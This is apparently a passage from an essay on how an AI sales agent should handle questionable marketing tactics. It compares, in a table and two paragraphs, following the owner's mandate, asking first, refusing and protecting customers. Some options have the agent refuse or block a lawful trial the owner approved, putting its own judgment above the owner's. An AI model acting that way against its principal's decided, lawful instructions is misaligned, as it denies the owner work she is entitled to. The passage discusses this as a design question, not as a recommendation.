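| Approach | False stock notice, owner silent | False stock notice, owner says yes | No reminder before a free trial ends, owner says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the mandate | Rejects it only if it is unlawful or the owner has ruled it out | Runs it, unless the mandate requires obeying the law | Sends no reminder |
| Ask first | Asks | Runs it | Sends no reminder |
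| Refuse what a decent owner would refuse | Refuses | Refuses, unless the real owner's answer counts for more | Depends on the imagined owner |
| Protect customers | Refuses | Refuses | Sends a reminder or declines to run the trial |

A sensible agent would probably combine these approaches. It would refuse to make false statements or use a customer's distress to close a sale, whatever the owner said. It would ask the owner about truthful tactics that customers would resent if they understood them, such as the missing reminder, and use other tactics without asking. This would keep the questions few enough for the owner to read.

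The trial with no reminder would remain a hard case. The owner has approved it after reading a plain description, her lawyer has found no rule against it, and many customers will pay for something they don't want. The agent could recommend a reminder and record how much money customers lose without one, but if it refused to run the trial, the owner could switch to a model that would. Only a rule that applied to every seller, like California's for longer trials, would reliably ensure that those customers get a reminder.
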